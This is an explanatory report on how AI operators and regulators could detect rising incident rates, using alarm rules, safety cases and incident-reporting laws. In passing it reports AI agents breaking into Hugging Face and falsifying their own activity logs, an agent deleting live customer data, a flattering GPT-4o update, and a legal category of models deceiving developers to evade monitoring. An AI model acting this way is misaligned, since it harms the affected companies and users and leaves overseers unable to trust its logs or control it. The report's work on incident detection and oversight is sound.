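Many other early signals turned out to be false. Some came from inaccurate estimates of past rates and others from errors in diagnosis codes. Testing several illnesses at once adds false alarms, just as monitoring several products does. When a signal appears, the agencies check the data and run a better comparison before they change any advice. That works if the checks are quick and the harm in the meantime is tolerable.

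### What carries over to deployed AI

All these rules depend on mandatory reporting. ICAO requires countries to maintain databases of accidents and incidents, nuclear plants have to report certain failures, and doctors have to certify deaths. Much less reporting is mandatory for AI. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025, and the EU's was not yet in force.

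Wei and Heim reviewed nine US industries with established incident reporting, and eight had official or other reporting systems in addition to independent databases. They also found that systems rarely succeed at both learning from incidents and keeping companies accountable, because people report less when they fear punishment. An operator that sets alarm limits from voluntary reports should therefore expect the number of reports to change when penalties change.

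The easiest condition for AI operators to meet is knowing their exposure. Airlines know how many flights they make, the NRC knows how many tests each pump has had, and health agencies know how many doses people have received. An AI company can count conversations or agent-hours just as precisely, although outside analysts usually can't.

Much of the data in the NRC's index comes from routine tests. Real emergencies are far too rare to show whether an emergency generator works, so plants start it regularly and count the failures. AI operators could also test their safeguards on a fixed schedule, for example by checking every day whether a confirmation prompt stops an agent from deleting live data. These tests would give a known number of attempts and a failure rate for each safeguard, but they would not measure how often the agent tries to delete the data in real use.

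AI deployment largely lacks stable equipment. A pump can stay in service for decades, yet the NRC discards data older than three years because reliability changes. At OpenAI's recent pace of releases, a three-year window would cover about 17 models.

AI operators also have fewer peers to compare themselves with. The NRC could draw on data from about 100 reactors, and Aylin and colleagues had data on 1,009 doctors. Only a few companies run the most capable AI models, and they do not publish comparable incident rates. Surgeons can also calculate each patient's expected risk from thousands of earlier operations, but AI operators have no equivalent. They could begin to build one by recording the type of task in every incident and in a random sample of ordinary use.

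The 737 MAX is the closest parallel to deployed AI, because every 737 MAX had the same software, just as every copy of a model has the same weights. Once investigators understood how the first crash happened, they knew the whole fleet was at risk. A single AI incident with a well-understood cause can likewise justify restricting every copy. To estimate the risk of waiting, the operator needs detailed logs of the failure and realistic figures for how often people catch such failures in time.

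## Reporting the trend in a safety case and acting on it

An alarm is useful only if someone has to respond to it. A developer can commit itself to responding by including the incident rate in its *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the rate then rises above the figure in the safety case, the developer can no longer use that argument to justify running the system as before.

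### How an incident rate enters a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A developer typically writes one before a major decision, such as a release, and an independent party reviews it. Everyone involved treats the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

For the example system, the objective could be a rate of at most 0.2 serious incidents per million conversations, which is one a month at current use. Suppose the system has had 12 serious incidents in 24 months. The upper 95% limit on the rate is then 0.87 a month, or 0.17 per million conversations, which supports the claim that the system meets the objective.

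A *safety performance indicator* is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case so that later data can test the claim. The idea is central to UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false or has lost its support, even if nobody has been hurt. The manufacturer then has to find out why and correct the vehicle or the argument. Average journey time is not a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

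The right threshold depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the safety case claims at most one incident a month, and the developer has to revise it only when the data disprove that claim. Disproving it would take about 19 incidents in a year, because a true rate of exactly one a month produces 19 or more in only 4% of years. If the true rate tripled from 0.5 to 1.5 a month, a full year at the new rate would have only a 44% chance of producing 19 or more incidents.

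If the developer instead has to show that the system is safe, it must revise the case as soon as the record stops supporting the claim. With a 24-month record, that happens at 15 incidents, when the upper limit on the rate passes one a month. The expected total reaches 15 three months after the rate triples. But even at the original rate, 23% of two-year periods would have 15 or more incidents by chance. The developer can avoid most of these unnecessary revisions by claiming a looser bound or collecting a longer record first.

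### Safety cases that developers and researchers have published

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that defines unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. No incident record could show that a system's risk is below that threshold, because by the rule of three it would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer therefore has to use its indicators to support lower-level claims in the argument, such as claims about how often a safeguard fails.

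The sketch argues that the system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, based on expert consultation, capability tests and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. It calls for a new safety case once improvements in capability or further training exceed a set margin, but does not call for one when incidents rise.

Cârlan and colleagues proposed a way to close that gap in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Their system links claims to safety performance indicators of the kind UL 4600 recommends, and partly automates revising the argument when the indicators change. They demonstrated it on a template for an argument about cyberattack capabilities. The demonstration shows how a developer could keep a safety case up to date, but not how quickly an indicator would detect a rise in rare incidents.

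In a pilot report on sabotage risk published in October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own harmful goals to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic has since made Risk Reports a regular part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A judgement in words is reasonable when there have been no catastrophes to count, but it can't be proved wrong by a later count. The pilot report does not give a rate of serious incidents, an alarm rule or an expected detection delay.

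OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extends the idea to the training stage, where exposure would be measured in hours of agent activity inside the company instead of public conversations. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that it has incident response programmes and is improving protocols specific to AI safety incidents. A response protocol helps staff handle an incident they already know about, but it is separate from an alarm rule, which specifies how many incidents in a given period require a review.

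Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, and say there is little empirical evidence that such cases work. A numerical claim with a published alarm rule is less open to that criticism, because outsiders can check whether the claim failed and whether the developer responded.

### Legal duties to report incidents

The main laws require companies to report individual incidents. None of the duties in the table requires a company to report an incident rate.

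| Rule | Events covered | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | No duty to publish incident reports |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The same incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish incident reports |
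| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly report on AI safety from 2028 |

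The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign it also agree to update the EU's AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved. Article 73 concerns systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and medical devices, and it will have little effect until the rules for those systems apply. An amendment postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according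 to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both cover the following events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
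- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A California report must give the date and nature of the incident and state whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must send its yearly summary to the legislature and the governor, under the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and publish the yearly report. The law firm Fisher Phillips calls the 72-hour deadline one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

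### Why reports of single incidents do not add up to a trend

High reporting thresholds leave a regulator with too few reports to detect a rise quickly. If one in ten of the example system's serious incidents met a legal threshold, the regulator would receive a report about every 20 months. As calculated earlier, even the best chart would then take about 20 months to detect a tripled rate.

Dividing the reports between several bodies delays detection further. Article 73 sends each report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Suppose four authorities each learn of a quarter of the example system's incidents, and each tolerates one false alarm in ten years. Each authority would need 12 months on average to detect a tripled rate, compared with 4.8 months for a single body that received every report.

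Adding the reports together afterwards is difficult too. One incident may be reported in Brussels, California and New York, and analysts cannot remove the duplicates from anonymised summaries. The EU also defines incidents differently from the two states. None of the duties in the table requires reporting the number of conversations or agent-hours, which analysts need to turn a count into a rate. A yearly summary can appear more than a year after a rise began.

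Gomez and colleagues find another gap in SB 53, which is framed around single incidents and has no provision for adding up related ones. They contrast it with EU rules that require financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

The Future of Life Institute describes a voluntary agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such information can help a company prevent incidents, but without incident counts and the amount of use, it cannot show whether incidents are becoming more frequent. To detect a rise, a regulator would have to ask each developer to report both figures regularly, using a fixed definition of an incident.

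### The breach that fell below California's threshold

The first prominent test of these laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and broke into it. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). The public learned of the attack from the two companies.

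Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the law might not apply. Nobody died or was physically injured, so only the rule on deception was relevant. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. Because the breach caused little measurable harm, the hardest condition to meet was that the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

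They wrote in July, before METR's investigation found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. That finding strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but does not settle whether the risk of catastrophe was greater. Arnold and Llerena object to this structure more generally, because a company often cannot tell whether an incident meets such conditions without investigating, and reports are supposed to provide the information that makes an investigation possible.

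According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach, but the EU does not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

### Proposals for wider reporting, and the objections

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on what data must be kept by developers, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, likewise concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

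Near misses would give regulators more events to count, but companies that monitor their systems closely will find more of them, so a simple comparison of counts would make careful companies look worse. Companies would also have to agree on a definition, and Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an open problem.

The case for covering internal use is stronger. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026),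 but a summary of assessments does not provide a count of incidents.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for some serious incidents. OpenAI's proposal is narrower than GovAI's, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Analysts should count internal incidents separately from public ones, because developers may run internal models with fewer safeguards. If the two were counted together, a change in the amount of internal testing could look like a change in the risk to the public.

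Officials and companies have reasons to resist a wider duty. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". More reports take companies time, can expose trade secrets and may distract staff from containing an incident. Arnold and Llerena add that if a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and no law sets a minimum standard for assessments, it has a reason to carry out fewer of them.

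They suggest reducing the burden of reporting with a brief initial notice, a fuller report after the incident is over, and periodic reports for less urgent events. Companies could also combine and anonymise some of their reports. A quarterly count of near misses, with the matching exposure, would be more useful for detecting a trend than hundreds of separate descriptions. The most serious near misses still need individual reports so that investigators can learn how they happened.

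A wider legal definition would also make the count jump, so regulators would need a period in which companies classify events under both the old and new definitions.

### A one-page report for the example system

An operator can fit what a decision-maker needs on one page. The report below is dated 31 March and covers the system's first 15 months. It uses the monthly counts from the earlier worked example, in which the rate tripled at the start of month 13 (January), though the operator would not know that. The dates within each month are invented.

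| Period | Conversations | Serious incidents, by date of occurrence | Share of reports expected so far | 12-month average at end of period | Highest CUSUM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–October | 50 million | 8 February, 9 April, 20 July, 2 September | 100% | – | 1.0 |
| November | 5 million | 6 and 24 November | 100% | – | 1.5 |
| December | 5 million | None | 100% | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| January | 5 million | 12 and 27 January | 100% | 0.67 | 1.6 |
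| February | 5 million | 17 February | 95% | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| March | 5 million | 4, 15 and 26 March | 80% | 0.92 | 3.8 |

The CUSUM passed the lower threshold of 1.67 on 17 February, which started an inquiry, and the higher threshold of 3.39 on 26 March. In this record, the alarm came sooner than it would on average. A reader who saw only the 12-month average would find a rate of 0.92 incidents a month, less than twice the baseline, but there were six incidents in the latest three months, or two a month.

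The completeness column is based on the operator's record of reporting delays and shows that about a fifth of March's incidents may still be missing. The CUSUM values are not adjusted for missing reports, so a late report can raise them but not lower them.

The second half of the page describes the alarm rule. A reader needs this description most when no alarm has gone off, because it shows which rises the operator could have missed.

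| Item | Inquiry alarm | Restriction alarm |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM threshold | 1.67 | 3.39 |
| False-alarm interval | 12 months | 120 months |
| Average delay if the rate triples | 2.0 months | 4.8 months |
| Chance of an alarm within six months if the rate doubles | – | 33% |
| Chance of an alarm within six months if the rate triples | – | 72% |
| Smallest rise with an 80% chance of an alarm within six months | – | 3.3 times the baseline |

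These figures assume that the baseline is exactly 0.5 incidents a month and that staff learn of each incident immediately. The last row is the easiest to misread if no probability is stated. If "detects within six months" referred to the average delay, the smallest detectable rise would be 2.7 times the baseline, but many rises of that size would take longer than six months to detect. The operator should state which meaning it uses.

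The page should also list any changes to the model, the definition of an incident, the reporting channels or the source of the baseline since the previous report. If the operator has removed an incident from the record or changed its date, the page should give the reason. Otherwise, someone could prevent an alarm by reclassifying one incident, and nobody reading the report would know.

### Actions agreed before the alarm

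If managers wait until an alarm occurs to decide what it means, they will decide under pressure from customers and a release schedule. The operator can avoid this by agreeing in advance on an action for each graded threshold, the deadline for taking it, and who may override it. The table gives one possible plan.

| Trigger | Action within one day | Who may override it |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM reaches 1.67 | Stop new releases, check the reports for errors, compare model versions and read the logs | The head of safety, with written reasons |
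| CUSUM reaches 3.39 | Return to the previous version or turn off the affected feature | A board committee, for at most 14 days |
| One serious incident with a cause that staff can reproduce | Block that cause in every copy of the model | A board committee, for at most 14 days |

Anyone on duty should be able to restrict the system, but only a few people should be able to override an alarm and keep it running. The person responsible for sales or the next release should not be one of them. An override should expire automatically, so continuing it requires another decision. If the rate has tripled, each 14-day override adds an average of about half a serious incident.

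The operator can estimate how often an override would be a mistake. If the rate triples about once every five years, as in the earlier calculation, the operator would expect about two real rises, one false restriction alarm and ten false inquiry alarms over ten years. About two thirds of restriction alarms would be real, compared with about one in six inquiry alarms. Closing an inquiry after a proper check is therefore often right, while overriding a restriction would usually be wrong. If real rises were ten times rarer, most restriction alarms would be false too, so the operator should record how often it assumes real rises occur.

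The plan also has to state when a restriction ends. A period without incidents is poor evidence that the risk has fallen, because the restriction itself reduces exposure. If the operator cuts use to a tenth and the risk per conversation is still three times the baseline, there is a 74% chance of no incident in two months. It is safer to lift the restriction after staff have found and fixed the cause, and then to increase use in stages.

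OpenAI took this approach with Astra, a model that it said had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack capability. According to Fortune (2026), the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. It acted on what the model might be able to do, without waiting for the rate of attacks to rise, and planned to resume once the controls were in place rather than after a period without incidents.

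### When one incident is enough

A single incident can justify action if staff know what caused it and can reproduce it. They can then estimate how many more incidents the same cause will produce:

expected incidents a month = uses a month × share of uses that meet the conditions × chance of serious harm under those conditions

Suppose an agent in the example system deletes a customer's live data. Staff find from the logs that a combination of instructions led to the deletion, and that this combination occurs about once in a million conversations, or five times a month. They replay the task 20 times on a copy of the data, with all the usual safeguards in place, and the agent deletes the data in six of the replays. The best estimate is 5 × 0.3, or 1.5 serious incidents a month from this cause alone.

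With only 20 replays, the true chance of deletion could plausibly be as low as 12%. That would still mean 0.6 incidents a month, more than the system's whole baseline. The operator should block the cause immediately, although one incident has hardly moved the CUSUM.

Even if all 20 replays had ended safely, the operator could not have dismissed the incident, because the chance of deletion could still be as high as 14%, which would mean 0.7 incidents a month. Staff would need several hundred safe replays to show that this cause adds little to the baseline.

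Such an estimate requires detailed records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. It notes that public incident databases usually lack sensitive details such as an agent's written reasoning, which could help explain why the agent followed a malicious instruction.

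Even the developer may be unable to identify a single cause. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. It withdrew the update within days. An operator that can return to an earlier version can do so once it has good evidence that the update caused the problem, and look for the exact mechanism afterwards.

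The estimate can mislead, as the forecast for the 737 MAX did, when it assumes people will catch the failure. If the estimate stays far below the baseline even with each safeguard's failure rate set to its highest plausible value, the operator can reasonably keep the system running and fix the fault in the next release.
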